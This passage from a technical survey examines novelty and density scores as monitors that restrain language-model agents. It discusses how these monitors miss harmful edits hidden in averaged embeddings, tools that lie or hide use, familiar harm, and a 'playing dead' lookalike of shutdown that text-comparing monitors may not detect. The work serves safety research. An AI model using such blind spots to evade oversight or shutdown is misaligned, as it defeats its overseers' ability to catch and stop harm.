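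The results depend heavily on what goes into the hash. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, Tang and colleagues' agent scored 0 when they hashed raw pixels and 238 when they hashed a hand-designed summary of the screen.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried SimHash on language models' written reasoning about mathematics problems. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones. In a safety method, this failure would be easy to miss because nearly every history would land in a crowded cell and look familiar, whereas with exact text counts nearly every history looks new.

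Dai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the embeddings, which they think can't capture a complex chain of reasoning in one fixed vector. But the hash may be partly responsible. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two vectors are then only 8 degrees apart, and they share a 16-bit code 48% of the time. If we subtract the shared part before hashing, they almost never share a code. Dai and colleagues don't describe this step, so the collapse doesn't prove that the embeddings had lost the differences.

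### Nearest neighbours and kernels

A nearest-neighbour estimator stores the reference policy's n vectors and finds the distance r from a new vector to its k-th closest stored vector. The distance itself can serve as a novelty score. To get a density, the estimator divides the share of stored vectors within that distance by the volume they occupy:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r^d},$$

where d is the number of dimensions and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A kernel estimator instead places a smooth bump K of width b on every stored vector and adds up the bumps:

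$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n\,b^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\Big(\frac{z-z_i}{b}\Big).$$

If b is too small, every new history looks new, and if it is too large, all histories look alike.

In high dimensions, the nearest-neighbour density estimate is far less stable than the distance r. With 512 dimensions, a 1% increase in r lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.01⁵¹², or about 160. A developer who only wants to rank histories by novelty is better off using the distance.

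### Covariance-based counts

Another way to avoid cells is to record how often earlier vectors pointed in each direction. Tuyls and colleagues score a new vector h by

$$\nu(h)=h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^\top,$$

where the h_j are the earlier vectors, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. This extends ordinary counting. If every state had an axis to itself, the score of a state with N visits would be 1/(N + λ).

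Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, λ is 1, and the 99 earlier vectors were all (1, 0). The score is then 0.01 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A vector of length 1 that points 10 degrees away from (1, 0) scores 0.04, so it looks four times as novel as (1, 0).

The score can fail to detect new combinations of familiar features. After 99 additional visits to (0, 1), the vector halfway between the two axes scores 0.01, as low as the two familiar vectors, although no earlier vector was near it. If one axis stood for deleting files and the other for working on the production server, then deleting files on the production server for the first time would score as familiar. A nearest-neighbour distance would detect this case.

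Tuyls and colleagues used the score on text to pick varied answers from a large pool, which reduced the number a checker had to examine to find a correct one. For one 14-billion-parameter model, checking became over 50% more efficient on almost all tasks. When they added the score to the training reward, the model did as well on a 2024 mathematics contest with 80 attempts per problem as a conventionally trained model did with 256. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reuses the method with 256-dimensional vectors. In both papers, the score compares a response with others to the same prompt, so it measures variety within a batch. A safety method would have to build Σ from the reference policy's runs instead.

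Dai and colleagues estimate a similar quantity without the matrix. They attach several value predictors to one model, train each on a different random part of the data, and use the predictors' disagreement as the novelty score. They prove that, if rewards and transitions are linear in the features, the disagreement approaches a multiple of the square root of the covariance score. The disagreement fell during training and was lower on the training problems than on two sets of unseen problems. This is some of the more direct evidence that a score computed from text tracks familiarity.

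### Coin-flip networks

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, get a count out of a prediction task that is impossible by design. At every visit to a state, they draw a fresh list of d random entries, each +1 or −1, and train a network f to predict the list from the state. The entries are random, so the best the network can do is to output the average of all the lists drawn for that state. After N visits, each entry of this average has an expected square of 1/N, and therefore

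$$\frac1d\,\|f(s)\|^2\approx\frac{1}{N(s)}.$$

For example, suppose that the vectors drawn on three visits were (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). Their average is (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which has a squared length of 4/3. Dividing by the number of entries, four, gives 1/3, the correct inverse count. The match usually isn't exact, and with 20 entries the typical error for a frequently visited state is about 30%. Because the network gives similar inputs similar outputs, it also returns a number for states it has never seen. Such a generalised count is called a pseudo-count.

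Lobel and colleagues accurately estimated visit counts in a gridworld where the network received only images as input. An older method based on a density model gave the same score to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

For a state very unlike the training data, the network's output tends towards zero, which would imply an enormous pseudo-count. A safety method could then treat the strangest states as the most familiar. To prevent this, Lobel and colleagues add the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1.

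Two methods from 2025 apply coin flips to language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents COPO, a method for training in rounds, where a model writes new responses and a second model ranks them. Bai and colleagues considered density models impractical here because they need powerful networks and must raise a state's density each time it recurs. A coin-flip network needs only a simple regression. The one in COPO has two small hidden layers and takes the last hidden state of a fixed language model as input.

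*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, a method for training language models on reasoning problems. Zhang and colleagues rejected ensembles of models because they take too much compute, density models because they are hard to run on batches, and prediction-error methods because there is no theory of how fast their scores should fall. They attach a coin-flip network to a second copy of the language model and score the hidden state at every token. Each partial text therefore gets its own novelty score, which makes MERCI the closest of these methods to a state density over histories.

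Zhang and colleagues also work out how to combine scores over a run. The inverse counts represent variances, so they add the inverse counts and then take the square root of the sum. For 100 steps with an inverse count of 1 each, this gives 10, whereas adding the square roots would give 100 and overstate the novelty of long runs. Their derivation assumes that the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, which holds for a mathematics problem but not for an agent waiting for a tool's output.

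### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained on visited states to reproduce the first one's output. The novelty score is the remaining error:

$$\nu(s)=\|\hat f(s)-f_{random}(s)\|^2.$$

The error tends to be large where the second network has had little training. Lobel and colleagues point out that the error has no natural unit and that how fast it falls depends on how the network learns. In their gridworld, it followed the true counts only loosely, and for frequently visited states it fell faster than a count-based score should. Dai and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues that applies the idea to language models by adding a network that predicts noise.

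### The model's own probabilities

A language model already assigns a probability to every text, so a developer can skip the embedding. Dai and colleagues use the average surprise per token of a response o to a prompt q,

$$\nu(q,o)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

In their exploration method, π is the policy in training. For a safety use it should be the reference policy.

The calculation is exact, but it applies to only one wording. An action that the reference policy would phrase in a thousand ways has a low probability in each wording. Averaging over tokens stops long texts from looking novel just because they are long, but it also reduces the effect of a single surprising token. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total surprise but only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 tokens.

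Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a third the size of the ordinary reward, because a model could otherwise earn it with improbable but poor answers. Reversing the bonus's sign would instead encourage stock phrases.

### What the training results show about density

The table gives results for the methods that added a novelty bonus to language-model training. The COPO figures are the best of three rounds, reported separately with and without the bonus, and the mathematics figures are averages over several benchmarks.

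| Bonus | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, Bai and colleagues | Win rate on instructions, Zephyr 7B | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| Coin flips, Bai and colleagues | Win rate on instructions, Llama 3 8B | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| Coin flips, Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Coin flips, Zhang and colleagues | Database queries, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 78.0% |
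| Surprise per token, Dai and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Disagreement of 16 predictors, Dai and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 46.5% | 48.6% |

All the bonuses helped, mostly by a few points, but this doesn't show that the scores are accurate densities. Nobody has true visit counts for text in these tasks, and surprise per token, which involves no counting, helped as much as several of the count-based bonuses. The gain from surprise also depended on switching the bonus off partway through training. A safety penalty would have to stay on, and when Dai and colleagues kept the surprise bonus at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2%.

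The scores also seem to respond to form. In the mathematics task, Zhang and colleagues' network gave its highest scores to new lines of reasoning, but also to Python code and specialised terms. They excluded the code from the bonus, along with repetition and rare characters that a model might produce just to earn it. In Bai and colleagues' last round with Zephyr, responses got longer while the length-adjusted win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9%. They suspect that longer responses looked novel, though responses didn't get longer with Llama 3.

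### EELMA and an agent's influence on its future

Visit density measures where an agent goes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate how much its choice of action affects where it ends up. For an action a_t in state s_t and a randomly chosen later state s_*, their measure is

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\Big[\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_*\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

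The value is 1 bit if an agent chooses evenly between two commands that lead to entirely different futures, and 0 if both commands lead to the same future.

Their method, EELMA, works in four steps:

1. Collect runs, and sample triples of an observation, an action and a later observation from the same run.
2. Embed all three with a pretrained text encoder, which training then adjusts.
3. Train one scoring function to pick out the true later observation from among observations in other runs, given the current observation. Train another that also sees the action.
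4. Subtract the first score from the second and average the result.

Each score approaches the logarithm of how many times more likely the later observation is than usual. The observation's usual probability is the same in both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves the ratio in the formula.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with those values. They then had a language model rephrase the observations, so that one position might appear as "agent is located at x=2,y=1" or "agent stands at x,y=2,1". With rephrasing, counting exact texts gave a typical error of 0.302 bits in the gridworld and 0.438 bits in the puzzle. EELMA's errors were 0.048 and 0.127 bits, slightly lower than without rephrasing.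 This is good evidence that a trained embedding can merge paraphrases.

The results on realistic tasks were mixed. On three of four simulated websites, agents with higher estimates also earned more reward. On the fourth, a shop, there was no relationship. One model had a high estimate on a simulated Reddit despite failing its tasks, because 40% of its runs went to real external websites. In a customer-service test with tools, the estimates ranked three model sizes correctly for airline tasks but in reverse for retail tasks, where the smaller models invented invalid tool calls and received varied error messages. A simpler measure, the spread of visited states, did worse. Its correlation with reward across that test was −0.71, because the more capable models made fewer distinct calls.

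EELMA also singled out a safety-relevant moment, when an agent gained access to a shop's administration panel. Song and colleagues had removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find the credentials on a hidden page. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the second average is off by at least 0.094 bits.

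Influence has a serious gap as a safety measure because it depends on the agent having more than one action it might take. If a policy always deletes the payroll in a given state, the action adds no information about the future, so its influence is 0.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Now record y = x² instead. Squaring is reversible here, so y contains the same information, but its density is

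$$p(y)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt y}.$$

Squaring packs small numbers closer together, which raises the density there. The point x = 0.01 becomes y = 0.0001, where the density is 50, while x = 1 stays at 1, where the density is 0.5. The first point now looks a hundred times as typical as the second, although the underlying events have not changed.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can rank the points by density in any order, even if the density model is perfect. Another change can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

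Two embedding models assign different coordinates to the same texts, so the history that is least typical under one may not be the least typical under the other. This can happen even if neither model loses information and both density estimates are exact, so more data won't remove the difference.

Density ratios avoid the problem because they don't change with the coordinates. Suppose x is uniform under the reference policy, as before, and has density 2x under a new policy. At x = 0.01, the ratio of new to reference density is 0.02/1 = 0.02. In the y coordinates, the new policy's density is 1 everywhere and the reference policy's density at the same point is 50, so the ratio is again 0.02. The discriminator that Laidlaw and colleagues use for occupancy penalties estimates a density ratio, and so does EELMA.

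But a ratio needs a second distribution. An occupancy penalty has one because it compares two policies, but for a novelty score on a single history, Le Lan and Dinh note that the developer would have to guess how anomalies are distributed. Probabilities of whole regions, such as hash cells, also don't change with the coordinates, but the developer has to choose the regions. Exact texts have probabilities rather than densities, so a change of coordinates doesn't affect them either. Le Lan and Dinh point out that these probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to split text into tokens and which texts to treat as identical.

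### How much data high dimensions need

A kernel estimate has two sources of error. Wide bumps blur the density, which adds a squared error proportional to b⁴. Narrow bumps leave few vectors in each neighbourhood, which adds an error proportional to 1/(nbᵈ). Choosing b to balance the two gives, for a smooth density,

$$\text{squared error}\;\propto\;n^{-4/(d+4)}.$$

Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^((d+4)/4) times as much data.

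| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 times as much |
| 256 | 2⁶⁵ times, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 512 | 2¹²⁹ times, or about 7 × 10³⁸ |
| 3,072 | 2⁷⁶⁹ times, or about 3 × 10²³¹ |

The rows for 256 and 512 correspond to the vector sizes used in *Rubric Curriculum RL* and in Tuyls and colleagues' method. Some embedding models output 3,072 numbers.

Texts don't fill the embedding space evenly, and the histories of an agent doing one kind of job may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. If that surface had ten dimensions, a suitable estimator would need about 11 times the data to halve its mean squared error, whatever the length of the vectors. A novelty score also doesn't require an accurate density estimate, only larger distances for unfamiliar histories than for familiar ones.

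The reply depends on the agent's histories varying along relatively few dimensions, which a developer would have to check. Good results with short projected vectors don't establish this, because a random projection roughly preserves the distances among a limited number of points even when the data really varies along thousands of dimensions. The check needs many separate runs, for the same reason the Good–Turing estimate does.

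### Small edits with large consequences

Even an accurate density would be of little use if a harmful history and a harmless one had nearly the same vector. Averaging hidden states over tokens makes this likely. If someone inserts a "not" or changes one digit in a history of about 1,000 tokens, and only that token's hidden state changes, the average moves by about a thousandth of that change. A harmless rewording of 20 tokens can move it 20 times as far. In the log-deletion example, the command with the wrong sign would then be closer to the correct command than one with a harmless change of ending.

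This is a simplified picture, because a changed token also affects the hidden states of later tokens, by an amount that depends on the model. The training results in the table don't measure how far a vector moves when a "not" or a number changes, since they record only how many answers were right or preferred.

Song and colleagues' gridworld provides some evidence on whether text embeddings can distinguish states that differ only in their numbers. Swapping the digits in "x=2,y=1" changes which square is described, but completely rewording the observation does not. If the encoder had tracked only wording, EELMA's error should have been high on the rephrased observations, but it stayed low. The test isn't conclusive, because confusing two squares from which the agent has equal influence would cause no error.

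EELMA has two advantages over an averaged history. It embeds each observation separately, so a digit makes up a much larger share of the text. It also trains the embedding to predict later observations, which favors embeddings that preserve any digit affecting those observations. Song and colleagues found that lightly adjusting the encoder produced lower errors than leaving it frozen.

Both advantages have limits for an agent with tools. If the developer embeds only the latest command and its output, the vector can't show whether an operator approved the command 20 steps earlier. Training on later observations helps only when those observations show the damage. If a deletion prints nothing, they won't show it until the agent looks for the missing files.

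A developer can test an embedding for this problem before relying on it. The test compares pairs of histories that differ by one harmful edit, such as a removed "not", a changed number or a different target directory, with pairs that differ only in wording. If the harmful pairs are closer together than the reworded pairs, no distance threshold can flag the harmful edits without also flagging the rewordings.

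## Using novelty as an alarm or a limit

A novelty score ranks histories from familiar to strange. To restrain an agent with it, a developer has to set a threshold and decide what happens when a score exceeds it.

Developers usually set the threshold using past successful runs. They score each run, choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold so that a share α of these runs score above it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use α = 10% and score each run by its most unusual step. They calibrate only on successful runs, so they need no examples of failure. A low α requires many runs. With 200 successful runs and α = 1%, only two runs score above the threshold, so a single odd run can shift it noticeably.

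Halting the agent is the simplest response to an alarm, but it can leave a server half-configured. In training, one can instead subtract a penalty of β max(0, ν(s) − τ) from the reward, where τ is the threshold. The penalty is zero for familiar states and grows with novelty above the threshold. It discourages novel states without forbidding them, because a large enough reward still outweighs the penalty.

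The program can also ask a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can query a mentor at any step and tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks more and more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can do almost as well as the mentor, while asking ever more rarely, if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and experience carries over between similar situations:

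$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here μ(x,a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, π^m is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. If x and x' are close, the action the mentor chose in x' must be nearly as safe in x. Text embeddings can require a very large L, which makes closeness a poor guide to safety. For example, if two histories lie 0.001 apart, and the deletion an operator approved in one would certainly be catastrophic in the other, L has to be about 1,000. The algorithm doesn't need detailed access to the embedding, but a suitable one has to exist.

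### How many alarms are real

Suppose one step in 10,000 is unsafe, and a detector flags 95% of unsafe steps and 1% of safe ones. In a million steps, it flags 95 of the 100 unsafe steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx0.94\%.$$

Perfect detection would add only five real alarms, so it would barely help. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. At that rate, a developer would need scores from at least 10,000 safe steps to expect one false alarm, and many more to set the threshold accurately.

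Such a detector can still be useful for review, since it narrows a million steps down to about 10,000 and keeps nearly all the unsafe ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend this use, ranking runs for people to check. It is much less suitable for interrupting an agent. If a task takes 100 safe steps and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%.$$

If every alarm halts the agent, it finishes little more than a third of its tasks. False alarms probably cluster in practice, because a task that looks unusual at one step is likely to look unusual at the next. In the extreme case, where either every step of a run triggers an alarm or none does, the detector interrupts only 1% of tasks.

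A developer can directly control how many tasks are interrupted by calibrating the threshold on each run's highest score. If 1% of ordinary runs have a highest score above the threshold, about 1% of similar runs will trigger an alarm, regardless of how the steps within a run depend on one another. This threshold is higher than one that flags 1% of individual steps, so the detector will miss more unsafe steps. If a run has 100 independent steps, for example, the false-alarm rate per step can be only about 0.01%.

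### Familiar now, unfamiliar later

A limit on the novelty of the next step can act too late, as a rule that forbids only Lost does in the disk example. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for robots and other controlled systems. Let P(s,a) be the density of a state-action pair in past data. A one-step limit allows action a in state s whenever P(s,a) is at least a threshold c.

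In a hypothetical log, 20% of the steps start a database upgrade. During the upgrade, operators took 200 different actions, each making up 0.1% of the log. Another 10% of the steps back up the database, and another 10% follow the backup with a status check that leaves the server unchanged. With c = 5%, the one-step limit allows both starting the upgrade and making the backup, but once the upgrade has started, every available action breaks the limit.

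A Lyapunov density model scores each pair by the greatest novelty the agent will have to face if it acts as cautiously as possible from then on. With E(s,a) = −log P(s,a) as the novelty, this is

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;E(s_t,a_t).$$

To compute it, start with G = E and repeat

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{\underbrace{E(s,a)}_{\text{novelty now}},\;\underbrace{\min_{a'}\gamma\,G(f(s,a),a')}_{\text{least novelty still ahead}}\Big\},$$

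where f(s,a) is the next state. With γ = 1, this converges to the definition above.

In the example, E is 1.6 for starting the upgrade, 6.9 for each action that can follow it, and 2.3 for both the backup and the status check. G is therefore at least 6.9 for the upgrade but only 2.3 for the backup. The limit is −log 0.05, or 3.0, so the agent may only make the backup.

The guarantee follows from the recursion because, with γ = 1, G(s,a) is never smaller than the lowest G available at the next step. If G is within the limit now, some next action also keeps it there, and the same holds at every later step. The agent can therefore stay at densities of at least c forever. The recursion is the safety Bellman equation from the disk example with the signs reversed and unfamiliar pairs as the failure set.

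For any fixed planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset on which an agent that plans only that far ahead ends up in a state of arbitrarily low density, even though it knows the densities and the environment exactly. Discounting partly reintroduces this short-sightedness. With γ = 0.9, a novelty of 6.9 ten steps ahead counts as only 2.4, which is within the limit.

"Lyapunov Density Models" tests its method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and insulin dosing. The agents planned with a model of the environment learned from a fixed dataset. With the best threshold for each method, the Lyapunov density model did better on all three tasks than a one-step density limit, a limit based on disagreement between several learned models, or no limit. Performance depended heavily on the threshold. The hopper fell over with a loose limit, reached its target with a moderate one,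 and stood still with a strict one.

The method doesn't fit language agents as it stands. The recursion requires each action to have one definite result, but a tool's output may vary. Using full histories as states causes a worse problem, because a history's probability can only fall as the history grows. If the reference policy never gives any action more than a 90% chance, every history with 100 actions has a probability below 0.00003. A long enough task will therefore violate any positive limit the developer picks. The agent needs states it can return to or remain in, such as "old logs gone, backup intact".

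### Detectors that read an agent's steps

The detectors built for language agents don't look ahead in this way. They judge the steps an agent has planned or taken so far.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first averaged the embeddings of a plan's steps and ran three standard outlier detectors on the result. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). Advani blames the averaging, which dilutes a bad step among good ones. Training the embedding model to place each task close to the plans that suit it raised F1 to about 0.82, but this method ignored the order of the steps.

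The final model uses both the task and the order of the steps. One network encodes the task, and another reads the steps in sequence and compresses them into 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the steps from those numbers. Training favours plans that match their tasks and that the decoder can reconstruct well. The model scored 0.88 on plans written as plain-language commands and 0.94 on plans written as tool calls. It took 32 milliseconds per plan, while the fastest language-model judge took more than half a second.

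The network learns from 5,752 normal plans, so its score is still a kind of novelty score. The threshold also depends on artificial anomalies, because Advani chose it to maximise F1 on a set that included them. GPT-5 made these anomalies, and those in the main test, by inserting one to three invalid steps into normal plans. Many were odd rather than dangerous, such as closing a music app halfway through a music task.

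The model also caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. These sets contain no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every run would have caught 100%. In the main test, the precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91 imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. At that rate, if one plan in 1,000 were anomalous, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The model did worse on longer plans, with F1 falling from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more.

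Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, move further away from novelty. They take a correct run, corrupt one step, and have a language model continue from the mistake. Because they know which step they changed, they don't need to label it separately. The mistakes include errors that make the task fail, wasted steps, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. They then fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 runs, half of them corrupted, to detect an anomaly and identify the first bad step. The agent can then go back to before the mistake and try again, although it can't recover a deleted file unless a copy exists.

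TrajAD reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the exact error in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model did so in more than 9.1%.

TrajAD learns to recognize certain mistakes instead of measuring novelty as distance from past runs, so it can pass a correct run that nobody has tried before and flag a mistake that agents make every day. That is arguably what an operator wants, but it gives up the main advantage of novelty, which is that the developer doesn't need to foresee what might go wrong. When Liu and colleagues left all tasks set in simulated physical environments out of training, F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when they were included. But the omitted tasks contained the same three kinds of mistake as the training tasks, so the experiment tests TrajAD on new settings but not on new kinds of mistake.

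### Outliers among a model's activations

A monitor can also look for outliers in the agent's own activations, the numbers its network computes while it works. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-m)^\top C^{-1}(h-m)},$$

where h is the new activation vector, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the reference vectors. Like the covariance-based count, it treats a deviation as more unusual if the reference data vary little in that direction.

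*Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance separated embeddings of 10,000 safe texts from those of 2,000 toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simpler version of Mahalanobis distance to the change in activations from one layer to the next, and has the model abstain when the combined score is too high.

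Naagarajan and Streif tested activations on agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers through tools. They standardised each activation using 64 successful runs and scored each run by its most unusual step. Activations had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for text embeddings, 0.640 for transcript length and 0.716 for step count. The figure for activations fell to 0.679 after adjusting for length. On failures without a tool error, it was 0.624.

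The text embeddings scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 when an open model did. Activations rose slightly with the same change, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text monitor's score can therefore depend heavily on who writes the other half of the conversation.

These results are mostly about agents that leave tasks unfinished. Only 66 of the 596 failures had a step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent gave up, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about detecting harmful actions.

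*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) studied harm directly, though in single responses instead of agent runs. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 across harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs, it caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe ones, while a classifier trained on unsafe examples caught 90% to 96%. A detector with an AUROC near 0.9 can therefore fall far short of the 95% detection and 1% false alarms assumed above.

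### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

A novelty alarm can fail by flagging something new but harmless, or by missing harm that looks familiar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a safety classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then added novelty scores based on activations and on how improbable the text was under a language model. The table gives the percentage of conversations each monitor flagged when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

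| Conversations | Classifier alone | With activation novelty | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of the kind in the training data | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
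| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of the eight harmful sets above | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Novelty helped detect several kinds of harm but hardly helped with those most relevant to agents with tools, even though the training data contained no examples of those harms. Feng and colleagues suggest two reasons. A lie about a failed tool may contain only a few surprising words, and averaging over the conversation dilutes their effect. A model's activations can also lose distinctions that didn't matter for its training data, so a new kind of harm ends up near familiar, safe conversations.

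A novelty alarm can also miss harm that is familiar from the past data. In the disk example, the reference policy spends 5.1% of its discounted time in Lost and 0.6% in Purging. An alarm that flags states below 1% would go off in Purging but not in Lost, when the payroll is already gone. Calibrating on runs that went well helps only if the developer noticed the harmful runs and left them out.

Harmless novelty is easier to correct. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the activation score's reference data cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average detection of harm unchanged at 44.8%. But the developer first has to find out which harmless situations are missing, and an agent on the open web will keep encountering new ones.

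Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they added two unfamiliar but harmless kinds of text to their test. The AUROC of one of their own methods, which compares an input with clusters of safe inputs, fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so harmful inputs tended to score as less unusual than safe ones. Adjusting the score within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. But the adjustment uses labelled examples of harm, so the result no longer comes from novelty alone.

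### When small shifts leave an agent safe

The case for a novelty limit assumes that an agent which behaved well in tested situations will also behave well in similar ones. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove versions of this for one narrow kind of good behaviour. They count an agent as safe if it eventually reaches a shutdown state that it can't leave, even if it does damage or resists shutdown before then.

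For language models, they define a state as the model's internal embedding of its input, plus facts about the world that the model can't see. They assume finitely many states and a fixed policy, whose action probabilities change at a rate of at most b as the embedding moves. The size of a change in the agent's setting is

$$\|\delta M\|=\underbrace{\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\|\delta S\|}_{\text{inputs look different}}+\underbrace{\|\delta T\|}_{\text{actions have different effects}},$$

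where |S| is the number of states, ‖δS‖ the total distance the embeddings move, and ‖δT‖ the total change in the environment's transition probabilities. If the change is small enough, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than

$$\frac{|S_{safe}|}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\|\delta M\|.$$

|S_safe| is the number of shutdown states. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown, and it is near 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time.

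If an agent has one shutdown state and enters it with probability 10% at every step, λ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 110. To guarantee a loss of at most one percentage point, ‖δM‖ must stay below about 0.00009. With a million states and b = 1, all the embeddings together must then move by less than 0.0000000002. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to allow more than tiny changes in practice.

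A novelty score based on embeddings also covers only the first term of ‖δM‖. If a server's nightly backup has stopped working, the agent may read the same text as before even though its deletions are now irreversible. The embeddings stay the same, and the whole change is in ‖δT‖.

Their other theorem covers agents that nearly maximise a known reward, and measures how similar environments are by bisimulation distance. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can make these agents unsafe. Suppose we replace every route to shutdown with a route to a lookalike state, where the agent sits idle but can escape with probability δ per step and earn more reward. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the lookalike is at most 0.01 away from real shutdown, and the agent waits 1,000 steps on average before escaping. As δ shrinks, the distance approaches zero, yet nearly optimal policies never shut down, a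 failure Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead".

They rule it out by requiring a minimum distance between shutdown and every other state. If all nearly optimal policies in the original environment shut down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, all policies that are slightly closer to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps on average.

This example doesn't defeat the bound for language models, because sending the agent to a lookalike state instead of shutdown counts as a large change in transition probabilities. But a monitor that compares embeddings may not detect the switch, since the text an agent reads in the two states could be almost the same.

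## Describing states by hand-chosen safety conditions

A lookalike of shutdown can fool a monitor that compares text. It can't fool one that checks whether the agent's process is still running, because that check concerns a single fact about the environment. Predicate abstraction builds the whole state out of such facts. A developer chooses n conditions (the predicates), each either true or false, and the abstraction φ turns a history or an environment state v into a list of ones and zeros:

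$$\varphi(v)=\big(p_1(v),\,p_2(v),\,\ldots,\,p_n(v)\big)\in\{0,1\}^n.$$

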